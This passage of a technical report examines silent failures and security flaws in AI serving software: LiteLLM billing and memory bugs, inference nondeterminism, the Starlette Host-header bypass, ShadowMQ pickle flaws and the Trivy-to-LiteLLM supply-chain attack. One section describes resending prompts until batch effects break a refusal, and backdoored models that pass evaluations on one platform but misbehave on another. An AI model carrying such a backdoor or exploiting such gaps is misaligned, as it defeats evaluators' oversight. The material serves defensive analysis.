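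Users noticed the problems, but their reports were confusing because three bugs were causing different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change to how traffic was divided, which had sent more requests to the wrong servers.

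### Correct answers at two to three times the price

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that passes an application's requests to many model providers. Attackers got malicious code into its releases in March and October 2026. It also had ordinary bugs, one of which raised customers' bills without changing the models' answers.

In a long conversation, an application resends the whole text with every new message. Providers avoid repeating all the work through prompt caching, which stores the results of processing earlier text and reuses them if the next request starts with the same text. For Claude models, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price. Writing one costs 1.25 times the normal price if the cache lasts five minutes, and twice the normal price if it lasts an hour. If something near the beginning changes, the provider has to process everything after it again.

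In May 2026, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began placing system messages (instructions from the application) in the middle of conversations, a change its changelog did not mention. Some older models on Amazon's Bedrock service rejected requests with this format, so a LiteLLM customer wrote a patch that moved the messages to the start of the conversation. LiteLLM included the patch in version 1.91.0 on 4 July, and the errors stopped. But Claude Code added a new system message about every three turns, and each time the patch changed the beginning of the conversation, which made the cached messages useless.

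*Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) gives figures for the customers who complained. The share of text that came from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending rose two- to threefold for the same usage. The prices roughly explain the rise in spending. If all the uncached text goes into the five-minute cache, the average input token costs 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.215 of the normal price at a 90% hit rate. At 35% it costs 0.85, about four times as much. The total bill rose by less, presumably because it also includes the model's output, whose price had not changed.

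LiteLLM's developers had tested the patch with single requests, but the problem appears only over several turns. The human reviewer and the AI review tools missed it, and no automated test measured cache use. A customer noticed the higher spending on 6 July and reported it on 8 July. LiteLLM released a fix on 10 July. Throughout the incident, users could rely on the gateway to return correct output but not to keep their costs down.

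Silent failures can also expose secrets. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that some custom guardrails (checks that operators add to requests) could cause it to write API keys into its logs in plain text. The requests went through normally, and LiteLLM lists the duration as unknown. A more visible bug in February, which made vLLM reject all of LiteLLM's requests for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), lasted about three hours. But another visible bug that month, which closed connections still in use, took six days to fix.

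### Two faults that did harm together

The bug behind LiteLLM's memory failure in September 2026 did little until two other things went wrong, though the failure itself was not silent. When a provider fails, LiteLLM tries again and keeps a record of each failed attempt. On 24 August a developer changed one line so that these records passed through a function that hides passwords and keys. The function worked correctly on the simple data it was written for. But each retry record pointed back to the list of earlier records, so when the function copied one record it copied the earlier ones too, and the data roughly doubled with every retry. At that rate, one kilobyte becomes a gigabyte after 20 retries.

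One customer's provider kept failing while Redis, the in-memory store involved in the ChatGPT leak, was unreachable. The retries made the records grow, and because Redis was unreachable, LiteLLM turned those records into a log message on every request. One process reached 61 GB of memory. The operating system killed dozens of processes between 7 and 9 September, and thousands of requests failed.

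According to LiteLLM's incident report, both failures had to happen at the same time. But according to the release notes for the repaired version, *v1.100.1*, a persistent failure of either one is enough. Both accounts could be right if retries alone fill the memory slowly and losing Redis makes it fill much faster.

Developers who tested each failure separately could easily have missed the worst case, when two failures happen together. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since a system with 200 components has 19,900 pairs. Simultaneous failures are not necessarily rare, because a single network fault can cut off both a provider and Redis.

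On 3 September, before the customer's outage, a developer fixed the growth in the next version. Two days later, LiteLLM declared version 1.100.0 stable without the fix.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A model's answers can also change when no software is faulty. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Language models compute many long sums, and numerical libraries split them up in whatever way is fastest for the chip and batch size.

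Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt mainly because its calculations can change with the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. People often blame the many cores of a graphics processor, which may finish their work in a different order each time. The paper argues that this is not the main cause, because multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on one processor gives exactly the same result every time.

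The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics processor, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

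Both birthplaces are correct, and most such differences are harmless. They also occur at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) found that rounding has little effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.1 and 0.9. A small difference is more likely to change a token in a long answer, and everything after that token can then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) tested 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, but the competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers can produce that gap.

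Differences between two machines can have causes other than rounding. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that a Llama model's standard prompt format included the current date. When their tests ran over two days, this alone caused up to 37.6% of the prompts to give different answers on different processors.

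### Using a safety test from another software stack

An evaluator may test a model with one inference engine and an operator may then run it with another. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much this can matter by running the same models on five engines and comparing the results with those from Hugging Face's transformers library. One small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with transformers. Three engines, including vLLM, came within 0.3 percentage points of that, while LMDeploy scored about 5 points lower and Ollama almost 17 points lower.

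Most of the large gaps came from hidden default settings. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt and penalised the model for repeating words. Switching off the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.4. Numerical effects were smaller, and they raised some scores and lowered others. The largest that Pape and colleagues describe was about 3.5 points, a net change of seven answers, on a science test with 198 questions.

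The choice of engine also changed how often harmful prompts got past the DeepSeek model's safety training, by up to 8.9 points. Pape and colleagues traced the causes only for the mathematics and science tests, so it is unclear how much of this gap came from rounding.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested how batch size affects refusals. Automatic scoring of three small models suggested that 0.51% of the safety results changed. But when Kadadekar read 63 of the answers scored as changed, only 17 really had, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and more changes went towards refusal than away from it. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspect cases on vLLM, 22 changed with the normal kernels and none changed with kernels whose results don't depend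 on batch size. The models in this last test were small and only one person checked the answers, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models.

A simple bound shows when such changes matter. Let p_A be the share of test prompts that get a harmful answer on the evaluator's stack, and p_B the share on the operator's. If the verdict differs between the two stacks on a share d of the prompts, then

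p_B ≤ p_A + d

With d = 0.0016, a model that gives harmful answers to 20% of the prompts on one stack gives them to at most 20.16% on the other, a difference too small to matter for rough comparisons. Rounding matters much more for claims that a failure is extremely rare. If the evaluator found only one harmful answer in 10,000 prompts, the operator could get up to 17. Different default settings can make d far larger. The DeepSeek model's mathematics answers differed between Ollama and the reference 27% of the time.

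The bound applies to a fixed set of prompts, but attackers can choose their own. If the model refuses a prompt at some batch sizes and answers it at others, an attacker can keep sending it until the model answers. Pape and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers on backdoors that numerical differences between platforms can trigger. A model with such a backdoor could pass every test on the evaluator's machines and misbehave on the operator's.

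Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the model, batch setting and kernels that users will get. Upgrades can also change the stack, and projects such as vLLM release new versions often. Repeating a full safety evaluation each time would be expensive, but operators can run a smaller set of prompts on the old and new versions and investigate any answers that change.

### Tests that catch silent errors

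The most direct test is to run the same calculation on a slower implementation that engineers trust. This test would have exposed Anthropic's compiler bug if it had used one of the batch sizes that triggered the bug, because the code that failed on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors. The trusted implementation can be much slower. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Pape and colleagues measured 12 tokens a second with the transformers library and 127 with vLLM.

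Rounding makes these comparisons harder, because a small difference may or may not be a bug. If the software always adds numbers in the same order, any difference needs an explanation. Fixing the order raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds in Thinking Machines Lab's test. *LLM-42* (Gond and colleagues, 2026) reduces the slowdown by generating text the fast way, checking it with a fixed calculation and redoing any part that differs. Only requests that need repeatable answers have to go through the check.

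Customers can also check a provider if the model's weights are public. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method where a customer sends requests at temperature zero and replays the answers on a trusted copy of the model. The paper also reports that tool calls from some companies serving the Kimi K2 model matched a reference only 61–72% of the time. Customers cannot replay Claude's answers this way because Anthropic does not publish its weights.

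Where exact comparison is impossible, better statistics help engineers detect small drops in accuracy. Suppose a model gets half of 10,000 questions right. If engineers treat its scores before and after a change as independent, they cannot reliably distinguish a drop of 1 percentage point from chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare the two versions question by question and count only the questions whose result changed. If the two versions are equally accurate, about half of these should have gone from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. If 1,000 results changed, a drop of 1 point means that 550 got worse and 450 got better, a split that chance would rarely produce.

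Detecting smaller drops takes many more questions. If the same share of results changes, detecting a drop of 0.3 points even half the time takes about 30,000. Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, so it could not have lowered an average score by more than 0.8 points. Kübler and colleagues reduced the number of questions to run by leaving out those whose results are unlikely to change, which removed almost half of one large benchmark while keeping most of the useful questions.

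Tests before release also miss faults that exist only in the live service, such as the routing error. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. LiteLLM now runs a weekly test that uses realistic Claude Code sessions and fails if errors, delays, cache use or spending move outside their normal range. This test would probably have caught the July bug, but LiteLLM has to run it on real providers and pay for the tokens.

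These checks have to cover the whole product. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more changes that had made answers worse in Claude Code and related products. The API, through which other companies' programs use Claude, was unaffected. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the account of one of these changes. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but it also did so on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. To catch this, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it for several turns.

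## One flaw in many AI servers through shared and copied code

The bugs in ChatGPT's database library and Claude's compiler did harm without an attacker. A vulnerability does no harm until someone exploits it, but if many products contain the same one, anyone who learns of it can try to attack them all. Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers found two vulnerabilities that had each spread to several popular AI servers. One was in a web framework that the servers install as a dependency. The other was in code that developers had copied from project to project, so no list of dependencies showed it.

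### Two readings of one web address

Every web request contains a path, such as /admin, which identifies the requested function, and a Host header, which names the website. Starlette, a Python web framework, uses the path to select which function to run. It also joins the Host header and the path to rebuild the full web address, in case other code needs it. vLLM and LiteLLM receive requests through FastAPI, which depends on Starlette, so they depend on it too.

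Starlette's developers confirm in their advisory, reproduced in OSV's public vulnerability database as *GHSA-86qp-5c8j-p5mr* (2026), that the flaw, CVE-2026-48710, was in Starlette itself. Versions before 1.0.1 didn't check the Host header before using it to rebuild the request's address, so a header with characters that don't belong in a host name could change where the path began in that address. Starlette still ran the function for the real path, but any code that read the rebuilt address got a different path.

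Many servers check requests in middleware, code that handles each request before it reaches the function. Middleware can demand an API key for some paths and leave others open, such as a page that shows whether the server is running. If the middleware takes the path from the rebuilt address, an attacker can disguise a request for a protected function as a request for an open one. The middleware then lets the request through without a key, and Starlette runs the protected function.

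People disagreed about where the fault lay. InfoQ (2026) quotes researchers who argued that each component behaves correctly on its own and that the vulnerability comes only from their interaction. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), vLLM's developers blamed web servers such as uvicorn for passing raw requests to Starlette, and Starlette for trusting them. The researchers' description is a little generous, because uvicorn and Starlette each had a defect: neither enforced the HTTP standard's limit on the characters a Host header can contain. This was harmless until somebody used the rebuilt path to control access. A fix to any one of the web server, Starlette or the access check would have stopped the attack.

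The security company X41 D-Sec (2026) found the flaw on 27 January 2026 while auditing vLLM, not Starlette. In *BADHOST* (2026), OSTIF, which managed the audit, credits a senior expert's manual analysis for the discovery. A reviewer who read only Starlette's code might have noticed an odd address with no obvious use to an attacker, and vLLM's check looks sensible on its own. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model missed the flaw, although it found more than 10,000 others in a search called Project Glasswing.

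### The servers that inherited it

OSTIF's list of affected software includes FastAPI, vLLM, LiteLLM, text-generation servers and most programs that imitate OpenAI's API. It also includes servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. A program that uses Starlette is vulnerable only if it also uses the rebuilt address for a security decision. X41 D-Sec found several popular projects that did, and vLLM and LiteLLM each confirmed it in an advisory.

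The flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. CIRCL's *GHSA-94f4-hr76-p5j6* shows that vLLM required the operator's API key only if the rebuilt path began with /v1, so an attacker could use the model without a key. LiteLLM's check had the same weakness, but the consequences were worse because the functions it protects include managing keys and changing settings.

Blocking every path except a few public ones would not have helped, since an attacker needs only one public path to imitate. Researchers quoted by InfoQ say MCP servers are at particular risk because the standard requires them to keep certain pages open to everyone.

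The severity scores for the flaw varied widely. Starlette's developers rated it 6.5 out of 10. X41 D-Sec gave it 7, recording no harm to Starlette but high harm to the systems that use it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49468*, which covers only the consequences for LiteLLM, has scores of 9.5 and 9.8 under two versions of the scoring system. OSTIF complained that Starlette's rating severely understated the danger to other projects. But Starlette's developers could not know what each program used the path to protect, and no single score could be right for every program.

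Scores are also based on the assumption that the other defences work. In April 2026, LiteLLM told users that it had inherited another flaw from Anthropic's MCP toolkit, which ran any command it received. LiteLLM reassured them that an attacker needed a valid API key to reach the flaw, but the same versions of LiteLLM also had the Host-header flaw, which could weaken that protection.

One advantage of a declared dependency here is early warning. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-161* (2026) listed the flaw under Starlette's name on 22 May, a day after the fix came out. A tool that compared a server's installed packages with this database could have flagged the flaw at once. LiteLLM described its own exposure on 1 June, and its advisory reached GitHub's database on 16 June, according to Vulners' *LiteLLM* (2026). vLLM's followed on 22 June, so an operator who watched only for notices about vLLM would have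 learned of the flaw a month after OSV listed it.

### When the flaw was harmless

LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+* names three conditions, all of which had to hold:

- The operator ran LiteLLM's proxy server and not just its Python library.
- The version was earlier than 1.84.0.
- Untrusted clients could reach the server.

A company that used only the library had no server for an attacker to contact, and a company that kept its gateway on a private network or behind another login was safe from outsiders. For these companies, f (the share of Starlette's failures that harmed the system) was close to 0, while for anyone whose gateway faced the internet directly it was close to 1. Similarly, vLLM was vulnerable if the operator had set an API key and exposed the server to attackers. The key mattered because without one there was no check to bypass.

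Many operators also put another web server, such as nginx, or a service such as Cloudflare in front of their own. If it rejects malformed Host headers, the attack never reaches Starlette. LiteLLM's formal advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), concludes from this that most deployments are not affected. But LiteLLM's longer notice says that some front servers pass the header on unchanged, and it calls filtering a stopgap. Starlette's developers add that the application must not trust other headers in which a client can name a host.

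None of them counted deployments, so "most" is a guess. SecWest's *BadHost* says that research and test servers often have no front server. OSTIF published its details because operators were upgrading slowly and researchers kept finding vulnerable live services. It also warned against relying on private networks, since an attacker who controls one employee's workstation may be able to reach an internal gateway.

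Attackers have used the flaw. According to stack.watch's *Host Header Validation Bypass in Starlette &lt;1.0.1 Leading to Routing Bypass*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities and set a repair deadline of 16 September 2026. The deadline was almost four months after Starlette's fix.

LiteLLM's developers fixed their code by taking the path from the original request, then searched for every other use of the rebuilt address and changed those too. This was worth doing even though Starlette had a fix, because Starlette's first fix checked the Host header but not the path, as OSV's later advisory *GHSA-jp82-jpqv-5vv3* explains. The remaining gap is harder to exploit because the attacker has to alter the path itself, and the altered path no longer matches any function on the server.

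### ShadowMQ and the copied files

A large model runs as several processes, often on several machines, that have to exchange data. Many inference servers do this with a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a convenient function that receives a message and turns it back into a Python object with pickle, a format whose data can run code when loaded. This is safe only when all senders are trusted, because anyone who can send a message can run programs on the server.

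Oligo Security, a company that sells tools for monitoring running software, found this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly identical code in other inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings that November, when the projects had got this far with repairs:

| Project | Repair | Catalogue number |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024: JSON, a plain data format, instead of pickle | CVE-2024-50050 |
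| vLLM | May 2025: a safe new engine as the default | CVE-2025-30165 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025: a check that the sender knows a secret key | CVE-2025-23254 |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025: msgpack, another data format, instead of pickle | CVE-2025-60455 |
| SGLang | Incomplete | None |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None | None |

Some repairs protect against more attackers than others. JSON and msgpack messages contain only data, so even a hostile sender can't use the format itself to run code. NVIDIA's check rejects messages from anyone without the key, but an attacker who takes over a machine that holds the key can still send a message that passes.

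The evidence that developers copied the flaw is strongest for SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo Security also traced Modular's code to vLLM and SGLang. The evidence is weaker for Meta and NVIDIA, whose developers could have made the same mistake independently, because the function is easy to use and its documentation rarely warns of the danger. The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause of the others. Oligo Security found Meta's flaw first, but this does not prove that the other projects got the code from Meta.

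Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the total does not show how many AI systems are vulnerable. As with the Starlette flaw, the danger depends on whether a stranger can reach the server.

### Why a list of dependencies does not show a copy

A tool that reads dependency declarations looks up each package's name and version in a database of known vulnerabilities. The database entry for Starlette, for example, names the package and lists every affected version from 0.1.0 to 1.0.0. When SGLang's developers copied a file from vLLM, the file took on SGLang's name and version number, so an entry about vLLM does not match it. ZeroMQ's Python library may appear in the declarations, but it has no entry for this flaw because its receiving function works as designed,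 and the mistake is using that function on messages from strangers.

Fixes do not automatically reach copied code either. Starlette's developers fixed their flaw once, in version 1.0.1, and every project that installed the new version got the fix. But vLLM's repair did not fix the copy in SGLang. Someone had to find each copy, report it to the right people and persuade them to change it. Where that has not happened, as with Sarathi-Serve, a scan finds no known vulnerability.

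OSTIF describes a "responsibility gap" because, if Starlette's volunteer maintainer had not fixed the flaw, thousands of projects would have had to protect themselves one by one. Projects that copy code always have to fix flaws in their own copies, but those copies do not receive bugs or malicious releases that later affect the original.

An auditor has to look at the code itself to find copies, and comparing whole files by hash finds only exact ones. Searching for the dangerous function would have found most of the ShadowMQ cases, although someone would then have to check whether strangers can reach each one. X41 D-Sec published similar search rules for code that misuses Starlette's rebuilt address.

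OSTIF warned that AI tools often include their own copy of the whole Starlette package, so listing the packages on the host machine is not enough. The operator also has to inspect the containers, which are applications packaged with their own libraries, and rebuild any that contain an old version of Starlette.

### From the advisory to the first attack

Another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42208, shows how little time operators may have to upgrade. The flaw was in LiteLLM's own code. LiteLLM checked a caller's API key by looking it up in a database, and versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 put the caller's text directly into the query. A caller without a valid key could therefore send text that changed the query, which is called SQL injection. The database also held the operator's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers.

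According to *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), LiteLLM published its advisory on the project's own GitHub page on the evening of 20 April 2026. The advisory entered GitHub's global database, which feeds many automatic alerts, at 16:17 UTC on 24 April. The security company Sysdig recorded the first attack at 04:24 on 26 April, 36 hours and seven minutes later.

The 36-hour figure is calculated correctly, but it depends on which event the count starts from. The attack came more than five days after LiteLLM first published the advisory. For almost four of those days, the advisory was public, but operators who relied on alerts from the global database had received nothing. Dholakia and Jaffer explain in *Security Update* that the repaired version came out even earlier. A careful reader could have found the flaw by comparing that version with the previous one. Other attackers may also have struck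 before the one that Sysdig saw. The 36 hours are therefore an upper limit on the time between the alert and the first attack, not a typical delay.

SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* slightly overstates the evidence. Sysdig saw someone try to read the three database tables that hold the most valuable secrets but did not see anyone use a stolen key, and Clark does not claim a confirmed compromise. The attacker already knew how LiteLLM names its tables, so Clark infers that they had read the public source code or had help from a language model. Clark concludes that attackers no longer need to wait for someone to publish a working exploit.

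A day and a half is too short for most companies to test a new version properly. They have reason to test, because ordinary LiteLLM releases later in 2026 raised customers' bills and exhausted their servers' memory. Operators who upgraded to 1.83.7 to stop the SQL injection also needed another upgrade a month later to fix the Host-header flaw. In May, LiteLLM announced that it had patched 89 vulnerabilities in four weeks, 78 of them reported by an automated scanner.

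Some users probably stayed on old versions much longer. On 3 April, LiteLLM announced that it had fixed CVE-2026-35029, a flaw that let users with few rights reach administrative functions. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports that six months later, the security company Check Point was still urging organisations to install a version with that fix. Check Point also told them to look for LiteLLM inside other platforms, where it may run without anyone having installed it separately. Organisations that use such a platform may have to wait for its maker to upgrade LiteLLM first.

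Even after an upgrade, a provider key stolen from the database keeps working until somebody cancels it, so Clark advised operators of exposed gateways to replace all their keys, even without proof that an attacker had read them.

### Sending the fix to some users first

LiteLLM announced a Private Registry on 27 October 2026 and opened it on 12 November. A registry is where installers download packages from. For the most severe vulnerabilities, organisations will get the fix through this registry before LiteLLM publishes the patch and the advisory. LiteLLM says it is doing this because AI agents can turn a public patch into an attack before users have had time to upgrade. It promises that all security fixes will still become public.

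One objection is that this leaves everyone else exposed. Suppose attackers need 1.5 days to turn a public patch into an attack and a typical operator needs 10 days to upgrade, which leaves the operator exposed for 8.5 days. If LiteLLM holds back the public patch for 14 days, organisations that upgrade through the registry within that time are safe from attacks based on the patch. Everyone else is still exposed for 8.5 days, but two weeks later. During those two weeks they also don't know about the flaw, so they have no reason to take simple precautions such as disconnecting the gateway from the internet.

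How much the wait harms them depends on whether an attacker learns of the flaw before it ends. Somebody else may find the flaw independently. In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, nic-lovin describes reporting the Starlette flaw in February 2026, at about the same time as X41 D-Sec. The flaw may also leak through the fix, because recipients can find it by comparing the old and new versions, just as attackers can with a public patch. If 200 organisations receive the fix and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

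On the other hand, developers normally keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Starlette's maintainer heard about the Host-header flaw on 4 February and proposed a patch on 1 March, but didn't release it until 21 May. No ordinary user had the fix during those months, and neither X41 D-Sec nor SecWest reports any attacks in that period. Private distribution would protect some users during such a wait, but it is harder to justify if LiteLLM extends the wait so that slow customers can catch up.

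The organisations that get the fix early also face a risk, because they have to install code that the public has not yet been able to read. A gap like the one in Starlette's first repair could go unnoticed for longer.

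## From a security scanner to LiteLLM in March 2026

Users who upgrade quickly get both security fixes and malicious releases early. On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, without exploiting any flaw in LiteLLM's code. They had obtained the token through Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own software.

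### How attackers took over Trivy

Aqua Security, a security software company, maintains Trivy as an open-source project on GitHub. Trivy's build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, build and publish the program. According to StepSecurity (2026), an autonomous bot exploited one of these jobs on 28 February 2026 and stole an access token, a secret string that lets its holder act as a given user or program. The attacker then made the project private and deleted releases 0.27.0 through 0.69.1.

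Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced the project's credentials over a few days. The Trivy developers' advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026), explains that in that time the attacker could have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets.

Suppose a pipeline has two tokens, A and B, and either one lets its holder read the pipeline's stored secrets. The owner replaces A on Monday and B on Tuesday. A thief who has both old tokens can use the old B on Monday evening to read the new A, then use the new A on Tuesday to read the new B. The owner has then replaced both tokens without locking the thief out. Cancelling both old tokens before creating new ones avoids this, but the pipeline has to stop in the meantime.

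Aqua Security's *Update* (2026) reports that at about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a ready-made job that runs Trivy in other projects' pipelines. A version tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and the project's owner can move it. Pipelines set to use version 0.34.0, for example, ran new code although nobody had changed their settings. The attackers also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. The altered trivy-action collected secrets before running the real scan, so users saw the usual results.

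### How LiteLLM lost its publishing token

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three causes on their own side:

- Every job in LiteLLM's build pipeline ran in one shared environment.
- That environment held long-lived tokens for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and elsewhere.
- The pipeline installed Trivy without fixing its version.

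The malicious Trivy could therefore read the publishing tokens, although a scan does not need them.

The date of the theft is uncertain. *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), by the security company Snyk, places it in a pipeline run on 24 March that installed Trivy through a Linux package manager. But Trivy's developers had withdrawn version 0.69.4 by the evening of 19 March. Unless LiteLLM's pipeline got an old copy from a cache, the attackers probably had the token for several days before they used it. Snyk also says that the pipeline ran on GitHub's machines, but LiteLLM, the better source on this point, says it used another service, CircleCI.

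The attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. As *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) notes, the source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. To check older releases, LiteLLM's developers had to compare each published file with the matching source code.

### Why a tool outside the product mattered

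Trivy was a build-time dependency of LiteLLM. Developers use such tools while testing, building or publishing software, but the tools are not part of the finished product. A complete list of the packages in a LiteLLM installation would therefore not have included Trivy.

Users of a PyPI package trust that it contains only what its developers put there. The trusted computing base for this property includes every program that can change the files before publication or read the publishing token. LiteLLM's pipeline tools shared one environment, so the base included every one of them, and even a spelling checker would have had as much power over the package as the security scanner did.

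Step 2 of the weakest-dependency argument was therefore true of Trivy. Once Trivy was malicious, attackers could publish anything as LiteLLM, so f, the share of the dependency's failures that make the system fail, was close to 1. If the scan had run in a separate environment without publishing tokens, a malicious Trivy could still have reported that vulnerable code was safe. But it could not have let attackers publish a new version, so f for this kind of failure would have been close to 0.

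The LiteLLM case is a reason to limit scanners' permissions, but not to stop scanning. Trend Micro (2026) points out that security scanners are attractive targets because many have legitimate access to secrets.

Removing any one of the attack's three causes would probably have stopped it. Running Trivy in a separate environment would have kept the token out of its reach, and pinning its version would have kept the malicious release out. The third remedy is PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which gives a short-lived token to one named job in a project's pipeline. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* argues that this would have prevented the attack. That is reasonable for a token stolen from a scanning job and used days later, but malicious code inside the publishing job itself could still use the token before it expires. LiteLLM adopted separate environments and Trusted Publishers after the attack.

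### The version that ran whenever Python started

The malware in the two versions stole the same kinds of data but started running in different ways. In version 1.82.7, the attackers put their code in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. A developer who used LiteLLM only as a library could have installed this version without running the malware.

Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file. Python looks for these files in the folder of installed packages each time it starts. They normally tell Python where to find more packages, but they can also contain code, which Python runs before the user's program. Any Python program that used the same folder therefore started the malware, even if it had nothing to do with LiteLLM. An operator who checked only programs that used LiteLLM could have missed infected machines.

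The malware ran the next time Python started after installation, which on most machines would be soon. PyPI and FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI research service, both write that it ran during installation, which is slightly too strong. The malicious version was a wheel, which pip only unpacks, and pip had already started when the new file arrived.

The malware searched for passwords and keys for cloud accounts, databases, source-code sites, cryptocurrency wallets and AI providers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), it also installed a program that could download more code from the attackers. If the malware found suitable access to Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, it tried to spread to all of those machines.

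### A bug in the malware

The startup file in 1.82.8 launched a second process to do the stealing. Because that process also ran Python, it read the same startup file and launched another, and the processes kept multiplying. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public warning, describes this as a mistake by the attackers.

A FutureSearch engineer had a plugin in the coding tool Cursor that needed LiteLLM. At 10:58, the plugin downloaded version 1.82.8, which the attackers had uploaded six minutes earlier. About 11,000 Python processes brought the laptop almost to a halt, and the engineer forced it to restart at 11:09. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's conversation with Claude Code during the investigation. Claude first concluded that the suspicious processes were not malware and probably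 came from Claude Code itself. The engineer kept asking, and Claude found the startup file at 11:40.

The engineer's own project was safe because it had pinned an older version of LiteLLM, but the plugin ran in a separate environment with its own dependencies, so the pin did not apply to it. Later that day, reopening Cursor triggered the malicious package a second time.

The attackers tried to slow the response by flooding the GitHub page where users were discussing the malware. Snyk counted 88 comments from 73 accounts in 102 seconds. They then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the discussion, so by then the attackers had access to more than a PyPI token.

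### How long PyPI offered the packages

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch later gave 46 minutes, and Snyk says about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI stopped people from installing the package.

PyPI's figure is the most credible, since PyPI runs the site and imposed the quarantine. It also fits the timing of the first report, which PyPI received 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, when the engineer at FutureSearch emailed PyPI. The engineer had just downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 in an isolated container to confirm the finding, so both shorter estimates, which put the package's removal at 11:25 or earlier, must be wrong. On PyPI's figures, the quarantine began at about 13:11, reasonably close to Snyk's approximate time of 13:38.

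The length of the window also affects the download count. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its assumed 46-minute window, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Neither figure is the number of infected machines, because one machine can download a package many times, and a company can download it once and install it on many machines. Some people who got 1.82.7 also never ran the malicious part.

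LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. During the attack, the malicious versions had about 780 downloads a minute. From this, PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs were fetching the latest version instead of a pinned one. The estimate is rough because downloads vary with the time of day.

### Who could receive the malicious versions

Whether someone got a malicious version of LiteLLM depended mainly on how their software chose which version to install. The table combines the account by Dholakia and Jaffer with the one by FutureSearch.

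| How LiteLLM reached the machine | Exposed during the attack? |
|---|---|
| Installed directly without a fixed version | Yes |
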